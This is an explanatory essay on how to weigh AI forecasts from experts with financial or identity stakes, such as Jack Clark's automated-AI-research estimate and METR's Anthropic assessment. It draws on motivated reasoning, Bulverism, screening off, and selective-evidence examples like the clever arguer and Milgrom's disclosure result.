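# How to weigh experts' arguments about AI when the experts have a personal stake in the answer

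## What is being asked, and who has a stake

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often come from people whose income, reputation or profession depends on the answer. They include employees of AI companies, mathematicians and programmers whose work AI may replace, and researchers who have built careers on warning about it. These people often know the subject best, so a reader can't just ignore them and wait for somebody neutral. The reader has to decide how much weight to give what they say, and in particular whether a personal stake should count against their arguments or only against the conclusions they ask others to take on trust.

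In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. The essay also gives a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, and relies mainly on rising scores on standard tests of what AI systems can do.

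We can compare Clark with an imaginary professor of computer science who has spent twenty years learning to do the kind of research in question, and whose estimate is 5% rather than Clark's 60%. The professor points out that benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear right answers, whereas much of research is choosing the question and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Clark's company gains if people believe the 60%, while the professor's standing is safer if the 5% is about right.

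### Arguments and unargued judgements

Clark and the professor have each given an argument and an unargued judgement. An *argument* consists of stated premises and steps that a reader can in principle check without trusting the speaker. An *unargued judgement* is a probability or verdict that rests on the speaker's word, including any part of a forecast that the stated argument doesn't account for. The professor's remark about benchmarks is an argument because anyone can look at the tasks in a benchmark. The professor's 5% is an unargued judgement because nothing in the remark leads to 5% rather than 2% or 20%. Clark's step from rising test scores to 60% is also an unargued judgement.

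Most forecasts mix calculations that readers can check with judgement, and the judgement enters well before the final number. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labour gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that match the latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, gives a median of February 2027. A reader with the data can check each of these estimates, but checking them doesn't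 show which to use, and the dates lie more than a year apart. The overall forecast, that such a system will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, is a judgement about how to combine them.

The inputs to that forecast also involve judgement. The biggest single influence on it was an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.7x due to AI,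 which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8, or about 1.74). The same calculation starting from 1.4x gives about 1.3x. Someone who hoped for a particular date could therefore choose the starting estimate that favoured it.

Secrecy makes experts' claims even harder to weigh. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. That evidence may be excellent, but outsiders cannot check it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, and Anthropic decided what METR could print. Staff surveys raise a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic had put to its employees about their productivity, and how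 long they had spent answering. Without such details, the average answer is hard to interpret, however many employees responded.

### Motivated reasoning, lying and honest disagreement

Experts' stakes are a concern mostly because of *motivated reasoning*, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the standard account by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants whichever answer is right, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people draw on. Someone who hopes to do well academically may recall past successes more readily than failures and construct a theory about why people of that temperament succeed, without noticing that they know enough to argue the opposite.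 But people also try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning makes experts harder to weigh, because it produces arguments, and the people who make those arguments sincerely believe they have been objective.

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, has studied *identity-protective cognition*, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence in whatever pattern supports the position that prevails in a group important to one's identity. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), he describes beliefs about such matters as climate change and gun control as badges of group membership. An ordinary citizen's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can damage ties with friends and neighbours, so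 reasoning this way may even be rational for the citizen. AI experts' beliefs, however, guide their own careers and investments, and mistakes can do them serious harm, so the theory probably applies to them only in part.

An *identity stake* is a forecaster's interest in one outcome because their profession, group, reputation or self-image depends on it. A *financial stake* is an interest in one outcome because their money depends on it. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, turned to identity because economic interests seemed unable to explain who believes what about climate change, vaccines or taxes. In their 2025 review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller discuss whether material motives bias people only through their self-image, and leave the question open. In AI the two stakes usually come together, as when the founder of a laboratory owns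 shares in it and has spent years building it.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying because a motivated reasoner believes what they say. An expert's sincerity is therefore no evidence that they are free of bias, and suspecting them of bias is not the same as accusing them of dishonesty.

It also differs from starting in another place. A piece of evidence should move a belief by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is

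odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that next year an AI system carries out a long research project unaided, and that this was 90% likely if Clark's claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3. Clark's 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The professor's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 3 to 19, or about 14%. Both have treated the evidence the same way, yet the gap between them has grown from 55 percentage points to 68. As Kahan warns, two sides' failure to converge does not by itself show that either is biased.

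Bias enters when people choose the ratio to suit what they want to be true. If the professor dismisses the project as a stunt and gives it a ratio of 1, the estimate stays at 5%. An enthusiast at a laboratory might give it a ratio of 10 and go from 60% to 94%. (In confirmation bias, which is closely related, people choose the ratio to suit what they already believe.) But a ratio of 1 can also be honest, for instance if the professor has seen five similar demonstrations and already allowed for them. People also tend to believe already what they want to be true. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) attributes the long dispute over partisan bias to the fact that rational and motivated learning often look similar. Experiments can separate them to some extent, but the reader of a published forecast can't run one.

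### Who has a stake

Laboratory staff and investors have the most obvious financial stake, because their shares are worth more if AI will soon do a great deal. People who have spent a decade building something would also like it to matter. Both motives favour the answer that progress is fast. Clark describes the 60% as a reluctant view, and the reluctance may well be genuine, but Clark still has a stake in the answer.

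Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from doing serious harm, have a stake in the danger being real. Their funding and standing depend on it, and often so does their reason for choosing the career. Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, and their update moved their forecasts back towards 2027. They also report that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Publishing such a miss can hurt a forecaster's reputation, but this model had predicted too slow a pace, so correcting it did not undermine the scenario.

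Commentators known for scepticism have the same kind of identity stake, and some also have a financial stake through books and speaking fees. Someone who has said for years that AI is about to stall has an audience that came for that message, and would have to tell that audience if they changed their mind.

Programmers, academics and, above all in 2026, mathematicians also have a stake, because their craft is in question. In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief, confusion and fear among mathematicians afterwards, along with some optimism. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) recounts that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president that same month to declare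 an AI "emergency". Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff consider the personal stakes highest for early-career researchers, so they surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026).

An expert's job doesn't reliably show which way they are biased. The obvious guess is that people whose work AI threatens will underrate it, and there is some evidence for this. Wang (2026) reports in *Defending Human Identity*, a conference abstract covering ten studies, that people who feel AI as a threat to human identity respond by denying its competence. But Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, responded to the September announcement by writing that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems. Ken Ono has conflicting stakes, as a mathematician who left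 academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math. He told some 150 students and academics at Berkeley that the profession they were training for might not exist, and met with anger.

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) is harder to judge. Its two MIT authors grant that AI can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, but argue that mathematicians will not become obsolete, because society will still need people who understand and explain mathematics. A suspicious reader will notice that they conceded only what they could no longer defend, as Kunda's account would predict. But what AI can prove and what mathematicians are for are different questions, and an unbiased person could easily reach the same two conclusions. A reader therefore can't tell from the authors' profession which explanation is correct.

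### Speed and risk

Experts disagree about at least two questions, how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be, and someone with a stake in one may have no stake in the other. *Fast-progress forecasters* expect AI abilities to grow quickly, while *slow-progress forecasters* expect them to stall or grow slowly. *Risk-concerned forecasters* give AI catastrophe a substantial probability, while *risk-sceptical forecasters* give it a very small one. Either view on speed is compatible with either view on danger. For example, an investor may expect very rapid progress and no catastrophe, and a researcher may expect thirty years of slow progress that end in catastrophe.

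Lifland and colleagues expect fast progress and are concerned about the risks, and they need separate premises for each view. Their trend lines are evidence about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They also hold that companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend, and this claim could be false even if the trend lines were flawless. An expert's stake in how fast progress is can also differ from their stake in how dangerous it is. A laboratory has a commercial reason to want progress to be fast and the danger small. A safety researcher's career depends on the danger, but its relation to speed is less simple, because short timelines make the work urgent while long ones leave more years to do it.

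### Scoring a forecaster

Once some of a forecaster's predictions have come due, a reader can check the forecaster's track record as well as their interests. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster has given a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should have happened. If only fifty did, the forecaster is overconfident, and a reader can *recalibrate* by treating the next 70% as closer to 50%. Good calibration alone doesn't show much knowledge, though. Someone who knows only that it rains on a third of days can be well calibrated by forecasting a 33% chance of rain every day.

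The *Brier score* also rewards confident forecasts that turn out to be right. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If Clark's event happens by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% will score (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and the professor's 5% will score about 0.90. If it does not happen, Clark will score 0.36 and the professor 0.0025. We would learn little from either result, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 5% will see the event happen one time in twenty, so a useful score needs many resolved questions.

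There are three main views about how to weigh what an expert says when the expert has a stake in the answer. The first is that a stake lowers the weight of judgements the expert gives no argument for, but not the weight of the expert's arguments, because a reader can check those. The second is that the arguments lose weight too, because the expert has chosen which true things to mention. The third is that readers should ignore motives, since opposing AI camps can always attribute them to each other, and judge forecasters by how their earlier predictions turned out.

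## First view: discount the judgement, never the argument

On the first view, Clark's position at Anthropic and the professor's twenty years of training matter only where a reader has to take their word for something. When either of them gives an argument, the reader should check the argument and ignore who made it.

Dismissing an expert's argument because of their stake is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, which means rejecting or accepting a claim because of how somebody came to believe it. If a child learns from a comic book that water boils at 100 degrees, the claim is still true. The origin of a belief does matter when a reader's only reason to accept a claim is that somebody else believes it, because finding out that the person was guessing removes that reason. But how a person came to believe a claim doesn't refute the reasons they give for it.

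In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis thought this mistake so common that he named it *Bulverism*, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he can win arguments without refuting anybody, by assuming that his opponent is wrong and explaining how the error came about.

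Lewis thought we should check whether a belief is wrong before we look for a psychological explanation of it. Suppose someone has done their accounts and believes they have a large balance at the bank. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis writes that to find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to work through the sum yourself. If the sum is wrong, you can then ask whether the wish caused the error. A commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) explains the distinction behind this advice by saying that all beliefs have causes, but a reason is a special kind of cause, and Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes.

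Arguments about AI easily turn into arguments about motives. A laboratory employee can say that a professor is frightened for the profession, and the professor can say that the employee is hoping to get rich. Both may be right about the other's motives, but neither has yet examined the evidence, such as which tasks a benchmark contains.

Lewis's advice works when we can check the accounts ourselves, but it doesn't explain why finding a sum correct should let us ignore everything we know about the person who did it. We need some probability theory to explain that.

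### Why a checked argument displaces the speaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the explanation in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He is now one of the best-known writers concerned about AI risk, so he has an identity stake of his own. In his example, a listener called Arthur hears two equally surprising claims about rocks, both made without giving any argument. He thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, 10%. Arthur then hears two claims about physics, each with an argument. He gives David's claim 90% because the argument is detailed and comes with references, and Ernie's 10% because the argument takes several leaps of faith, though Ernie says it is the best he can give.

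Someone who fully knows an argument has little left to learn from the speaker's authority, but knowing the authority doesn't remove the wish to hear the argument. Suppose Barry and Charles now both present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out. Barry's advantage over Charles nearly disappears. But if Arthur learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David's advantage over Ernie doesn't change.

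Yudkowsky explains the difference with the example of a garden sprinkler. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery about 90% of the time. At night the sprinkler is on a tenth of the time, so if all we know is that it's night, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 9%. Once we know the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90% whether or not we know it's night, because the hour affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

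In general, A *screens off* B when, once A is known, learning B no longer changes the probability of the conclusion. For experts, the causal chain is

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief.

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief therefore tells us about the truth only by telling us that there are probably good arguments somewhere. When we have the argument itself, we no longer need the hint:

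P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

### From authority to bias

The essay is about credentials, but the diagram extends to stakes. A stake is a second cause of the expert's belief:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief ← stake.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two arrows meet at the sum of two dice. Normally you can't infer anything about the second die from the first. But if you know that they add up to 7 and the first shows 6, you can infer that the second shows 1. Similarly, whether there is a good case for rapid AI progress doesn't depend on where Clark works. But once we know that Clark expects rapid progress, the good case and the employer become rival explanations of that belief. The more the employer explains it, the less we need the good case to explain it. So it is reasonable to discount an interested expert's judgement when it comes without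 an argument.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the evidence makes a good case for it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A disinterested expert believes the claim 90% of the time when the case is good and 10% of the time when it is bad. For an expert with a stake, those figures are 90% and 80%.

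The disinterested expert will then believe a true claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and a false one with probability 0.26, so learning that they believe a claim raises a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 74%. The expert with a stake will believe a true claim with probability 0.88 and a false one with probability 0.82, so learning that they believe it raises the listener's confidence only to 52%.

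| What the reader knows | Expert without a stake | Expert with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the expert believes the claim | 74% | 52% |
| The case, checked and found good | 80% | 80% |
| The case, checked and found bad | 20% | 20% |

The stake lowers the weight of the expert's word by 22 percentage points but does not change the weight of an argument that has been checked. The last row shows that a bad argument is still bad when the speaker is neutral, which is a difficulty for people who like to defer to neutral experts.

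One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that Yudkowsky had assumed his conclusion. He drew the arrow from argument to expert, the commenter said, because he already believed that arguments move experts. Someone who thought that authority makes something count as evidence, as the commenter believed medieval scholars did, could reword the essay and conclude that authority screens off argument. Another commenter gave the best reply, which was that the arrow runs from evidence to experts because we often see experts change their beliefs in response to evidence and never see evidence change in response to what experts believe.

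That reply seems right, and thinking about stakes strengthens it. An expert's belief makes the argument redundant only if it carries all the information in the argument, and a belief that depends partly on a salary can't do that. In the table, somebody who knows only that the interested expert believes the claim is at 52%, and examining the argument itself will move them to either 80% or 20%. But the reply doesn't address the possibility that an expert's stake, though it can't change the evidence, may affect which argument they choose to write down, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would lead us to expect.

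### Whether an opinion adds anything to shared evidence

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what to do when equally competent people disagree. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) defines *epistemic peers* as people who know the evidence and arguments on a question equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. He argues that someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence needn't give up a view merely because a peer rejects it.

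Kelly grants that we should often defer to people who have seen more evidence than we have, or who are less biased. In such cases their belief stands in for evidence we can't see. But once we have the evidence too, counting their belief as a further reason looks like counting the same evidence twice. The believers themselves don't count it. If asked why AI progress will be slow, the professor will cite benchmarks and experiments but not the belief itself, so it would be odd for listeners to count it.

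Kelly compares this to car insurance. Teenagers as a group drive more recklessly than other people, so an insurer who knows only a driver's age should use it, but one who knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove should ignore the age. Similarly, under the legal rule of best evidence, a court may accept a transcript when the original document is lost, but not when the original is available.

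He also points out that the distribution of opinion can be accidental. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, the survivors would all agree, but the arguments of the dead would be as good as before. Something milder may happen in AI. People who expect the technology to fail seldom apply to build it, so the near-agreement inside a laboratory may partly reflect who applied.

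Kelly does not regard the double-counting argument as decisive, and he calls the way opinions and evidence interact extremely complicated. His fallback argument grants that opinions count as extra evidence. If you and I reach opposite conclusions from the same material, and our opinions cancel out, the material still favours whichever side it favoured before. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, later allowed that evidence from other people's opinions can eventually swamp the original evidence, but only if many people reached their opinions more or less independently. It is not obvious that a few hundred people with the same employer and the same kind of shares have done so.

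Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, considers a person who looks at some evidence and judges for themselves that a claim is true. They might now have two items in the claim's favour, the evidence and the fact that a rational person (themselves) was persuaded by it. Or they might have only one, because the evidence screens off the judgement or because the judgement screens off the evidence. Weatherson argues against the last of these, the thesis that judgements screen evidence.

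The thesis is more plausible than it sounds. Detectives look for fingerprints to find out whether a suspect was at the scene, and once they know he was, the fingerprints are of no further interest. Perhaps we likewise collect evidence to reach a judgement, and can put the evidence aside when we have one. Weatherson argues that several well-known positions need something like this thesis, including Adam Elga's view that we should give a peer's opinion the same weight as our own. David Christensen's example of a tired doctor also seems to need it. The doctor makes a diagnosis, then becomes less confident when a nurse tells the doctor that he has been awake for 36 hours, although nothing about the patient has changed.

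If the thesis were true, the first view would be hard to defend. A reader who had worked through the professor's argument and found it sound would know only that they had judged it sound. The value of that fact would depend on the reader's own competence and wishes, so checking an argument would still require assessing a person.

Weatherson has two main objections to it. One is about Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift, when doctors are usually too cautious. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but there is a realistic chance that it would do harm, and further tests would settle the matter. If her judgement had replaced the medical evidence, she ought to correct that judgement for the usual excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once. That would be terrible medicine, because the evidence still includes the possibility of harm, even if tired doctors are usually too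 cautious.

The other objection is that this leads to a regress. If my judgement replaces my evidence, then my next judgement, which I base on the first, should replace the first, and so on until I have no evidence left. One could stop the regress by allowing only judgements that survive reflection on one's own habits, but that can rule out almost every probability. Suppose somebody knows they are slightly overconfident about baseball, so that when they say 75% the right figure is 73%. Once they correct to 73%, they have the same reason to correct again. In Weatherson's version of the case, only 0, 50% and 100% never need correcting, and it would be absurd to forecast baseball with only those three.

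These objections seem strong enough to defeat the thesis, but that doesn't prove that evidence screens off judgements completely, since both could still count. The first view can take from Weatherson the claim that a checked argument keeps its force when doubts arise about the people who judged it.

### When a reader can ignore the source

Readers can completely disregard who made an argument only if they can verify its premises and follow its steps, and the speaker has not withheld anything relevant.

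Yudkowsky's story accounts for the need to verify an argument by having Arthur look up the references. Readers can't fully verify METR's assessment of Anthropic because of the redactions, however clear the reasoning in the published part is.

People who can't follow an argument often think they can. One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* imagines a high-school student who checks every line of a proof and finds no errors, and a mathematician who glances at it and says it is invalid. Most of us would believe the mathematician. In a comment quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Aaronson says he gets emails every day from people with crackpot ideas about P versus NP, a central open problem in computer science. They have presumably checked their own arguments and found them convincing, but Aaronson suspects that some of them would do better just to trust experts.

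Zack M. Davis's *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025) puts this in terms of probability. A comment had pointed out a mathematical error in one of Davis's blog posts. It would have been just as correct if a language model had written it, or a program printing random characters, so once readers have the text, knowing its source adds no information about whether it is right. But Davis adds that this holds only if readers know what the text is worth. When they can judge it only imperfectly, they can reasonably consider who wrote it. A commenter replied that authorship also saves work, because readers who trust the person making a correction needn't redo the mathematics.

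Suppose, keeping the invented numbers above, that a reader recognises a good case 90% of the time but mistakes a bad case for a good one 30% of the time. If this reader finds the case good, the claim has a 78% chance of being true when the expert has no stake and a 66% chance when the expert has one. The gap has shrunk from 22 points to 12, and it would close only if the reader never made mistakes. So an ordinary reader of a technical argument should still give the expert's stake some weight, but less the better they understand the subject.

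Yudkowsky qualifies the last requirement, that the speaker withhold nothing relevant, more than the others. He stipulates that Ernie's argument contains every step Ernie took and all the support he relied on, but real arguments seldom do. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't tell us what that person missed. Some steps also rest on intuitions that nobody can reproduce without the same thirty years of experience. So Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than to the same statement from himself, though a good argument easily outweighs this small advantage. He writes that "algebra trumps authority" to explain how he could find a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

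The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the comments that full technical cases an audience can understand are rare, and that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter noticed that the diagram uses one name for both the arguments that persuaded the expert and the argument the expert gives you, though only the first lies on the path from truth to belief.

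Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson but replied that people usually trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, so relying more on argument is still a good habit. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them alone will do even worse than someone who tries to pick the right authority. Hanson wasn't sure that people trust authority either too much or too little overall. A much later commenter thought that trusting authority too little had become common by 2024, with popular cranks beating experts in debates before audiences who overrated their own understanding.

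Hanson's objection is serious, but it doesn't justify discounting a premise the reader has verified. It shows that part of the case is missing, and the reader has to rely on the expert for that part. The expert's experience is a reason to trust them more on it, though their stake is a reason to trust them less.

### A proof checked by computer

All three requirements hold for a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from earlier steps. Suppose an AI company that badly needs good news publishes such a proof of a famous conjecture. The axioms are public, and the program checks the steps, so it doesn't matter that hardly any reader could. The company also can't have spoiled the result by withholding something, because a valid deduction stays valid whatever else turns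 out to be true, unlike a case built on ordinary evidence, which one new fact can overturn.

The company's motives are now irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. A reader should still check that the formal statement matches the announcement, since a company could prove something easier than the famous conjecture and give it the same name. But anyone who knows the definitions can check that too.

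Before a conjecture is proved, a mathematician's hunch that it is true is useful evidence, and a reader should weigh it by the mathematician's experience and interests. Once there is a checked proof, the hunch adds no further evidence. Motives matter again when a company says what the theorem implies for its next model or for the future of mathematicians, because the proof doesn't address either.

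Proofs about what one should do are an exception. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* pointed out that whoever supplies the proofs could exploit an agent that acts on any valid proof that one action has the best outcome. This is possible because the agent's trust in a proof can help make the proved statement true, which can't happen with a theorem about numbers.

### A forecast of when AI will replace researchers

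The requirements hold only partly for Clark's forecast. Readers can check both Clark's benchmark scores and the professor's remark about the tasks, so neither speaker's job is a reason to doubt either claim. The two arguments are compatible, and a reader who accepts both should let both affect the estimate, whoever made them.

But a reader can't follow any steps from rising scores to 60%. Suppose a reader accepts Clark's evidence and the professor's, thinks about both as carefully as possible, and arrives at 25%. The gap between 25% and Clark's 60% then comes from Clark's judgement, and the gap between 25% and the professor's 5% comes from the professor's. Each judgement may reflect real knowledge, such as what it is like to watch an AI system run experiments every day, or how often a promising research idea fails for reasons that no test would detect. Each may also reflect what the speaker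 would like to be true. On the first view, the reader should discount these judgements because of the speakers' stakes, but should not discount the arguments that led to 25%.

The same division applies to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. A mistake in one of their extrapolations would be a mistake no matter who made it, but a stake in short timelines could affect which extrapolation they trust.

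However, the 25% is less reliable than it looks. Clark and the professor supplied most of the material behind it, and each has probably seen dozens of relevant results. The reader can verify every result they mention and still not know which ones they left out.

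## Second view: discount the argument too, because arguments are selected

On the second view, an expert's stake lowers the weight of their argument as well as their word, even if every premise is true and every step is valid. Experts on AI have seen far more evidence than they can fit in an essay, so they have to choose what to mention, and what they hope is true can influence the choice. They may then present *selected evidence*, which is true but chosen because it favours one side, with other evidence left out.

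The tobacco industry selected evidence on purpose. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions that the industry spent a great deal on research, partly to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader could have checked such a study, found nothing wrong with it, and still been badly misled about what causes most lung cancer.

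Experts can do much the same without meaning to. Someone who hopes that AI progress will be fast may search for supporting results and stop once they feel sure. When they find an unwelcome result, they may examine its methods closely, find a real flaw and dismiss the result, though they would have found similar flaws in the welcome results if they had looked. By the time they write, nearly everything they have left supports them, and they sincerely believe that they followed the evidence. If Kunda is right that people with a motive try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, they will also tend to choose evidence that survives checking, so checking the argument, as the first view recommends, would reveal nothing.

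### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky, whose essay on authority supports the first view, also supplied the best-known example for the second. In *The Bottom Line*, he imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A.

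Because the arguer chose the conclusion before considering any signs, the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who first lists the signs on both boxes and then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in B. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so that number is evidence about the diamond.

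But the signs above the arguer's conclusion are real. Suppose the buyer can't inspect the boxes, and the law forbids the arguer to lie. Each sign is then valid evidence, so it seems that the buyer must take them all into account and that an arguer with enough signs to choose from could persuade the buyer of anything. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers that when the buyer learns that box B has a blue stamp, the buyer also learns that this arguer chose to mention it.

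His simplest example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability rises to 89%. If they were reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

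The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A game-show contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, the third door has a two-thirds chance of hiding the money. If the host always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, the first and third doors are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked correctly, the contestant should keep the first door.

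### Ten results about AI

Suppose there are ten independent results about AI, each pointing to either fast or slow progress. Each result has a 60% chance of pointing to fast progress if progress will be fast, and a 40% chance if it will be slow. A result that points to fast progress therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that points to slow progress has a ratio of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The reader starts with even odds.

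An expert who expects fast progress shows the reader four results, all favourable. A naive reader calculates

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

and concludes that fast progress is 84% likely. But if the reader knows that the expert withheld six results that point the other way, the calculation becomes

1.5⁴ × (1/1.5)⁶ ≈ 0.44,

and fast progress is only 31% likely. The expert has said nothing false. The four results also count for as much in the second calculation as in the first, since each still multiplies the odds by 1.5. The naive reader's mistake was to treat the four as if they were all the results, or a fair sample of them.

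The reader can do the second calculation without seeing the six results if they know how the expert chose. Suppose instead that the expert had room for only four results and would have chosen favourable ones if possible. The reader then learns only that at least four of the ten are favourable. The probability of that is about 95% if progress will be fast and 62% if it will be slow.

| How the expert came to show four favourable results | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fast progress |
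|---|---|---|
| Picked four before seeing which way they pointed | 5.1 | 84% |
| Had room for four and picked the best | 1.5 | 60% |
| Showed every favourable result out of ten | 0.44 | 31% |

If an expert has ten results and shows all the favourable ones, five should leave the reader at 50%, and it takes seven to justify the 84% that the naive reader reached after four. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who signs as "g", gave a general rule that readers should compare the items presented with what an equally skilled arguer would present if the evidence were evenly balanced. Their confidence should rise if the items are better than that and fall if they are worse.

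Another commenter suggested that the buyer should become more doubtful on learning that a clever arguer is about to speak. But "g" replied that if lightning killed the arguer before they presented any evidence, the buyer would have no reason to move from even odds. This seems right, and it applies to experts with a stake too. Learning that an expert has a motive to argue for fast progress should change how the reader weighs the evidence that expert presents, but it is not itself evidence for slow progress.

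Leaving results out also does more harm than stopping the search early. Suppose an expert with an endless supply of results examines them one at a time and publishes as soon as the favourable ones lead by two. The expert is certain to reach that lead eventually if progress will be fast, and has a 44% chance of reaching it if progress will be slow. The likelihood ratio of their publishing is therefore 1/0.44, or 2.25, which is also what a reader would get by multiplying together the likelihood ratios of all the results the expert examined. So an expert who stops early but reports every result does not mislead readers. If the expert examined seven favourable and five unfavourable results but reports only the seven, a naive reader will put the probability of fast progress at 94%, when it should be 69%.

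dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for a false claim than for a true one, so a clever arguer's success is still weak evidence that the claim is true. In the middle row of the table, for example, the expert was always going to argue for fast progress, but would have been less likely to find four good results if progress were going to be slow.

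### What a buyer can infer from silence

Economists have worked out conditions under which selection misleads no one. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose commission rises with the amount a buyer purchases. The salesman can conceal data but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom proved that if the buyer interprets every report rationally, with the salesman's motives in mind, the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

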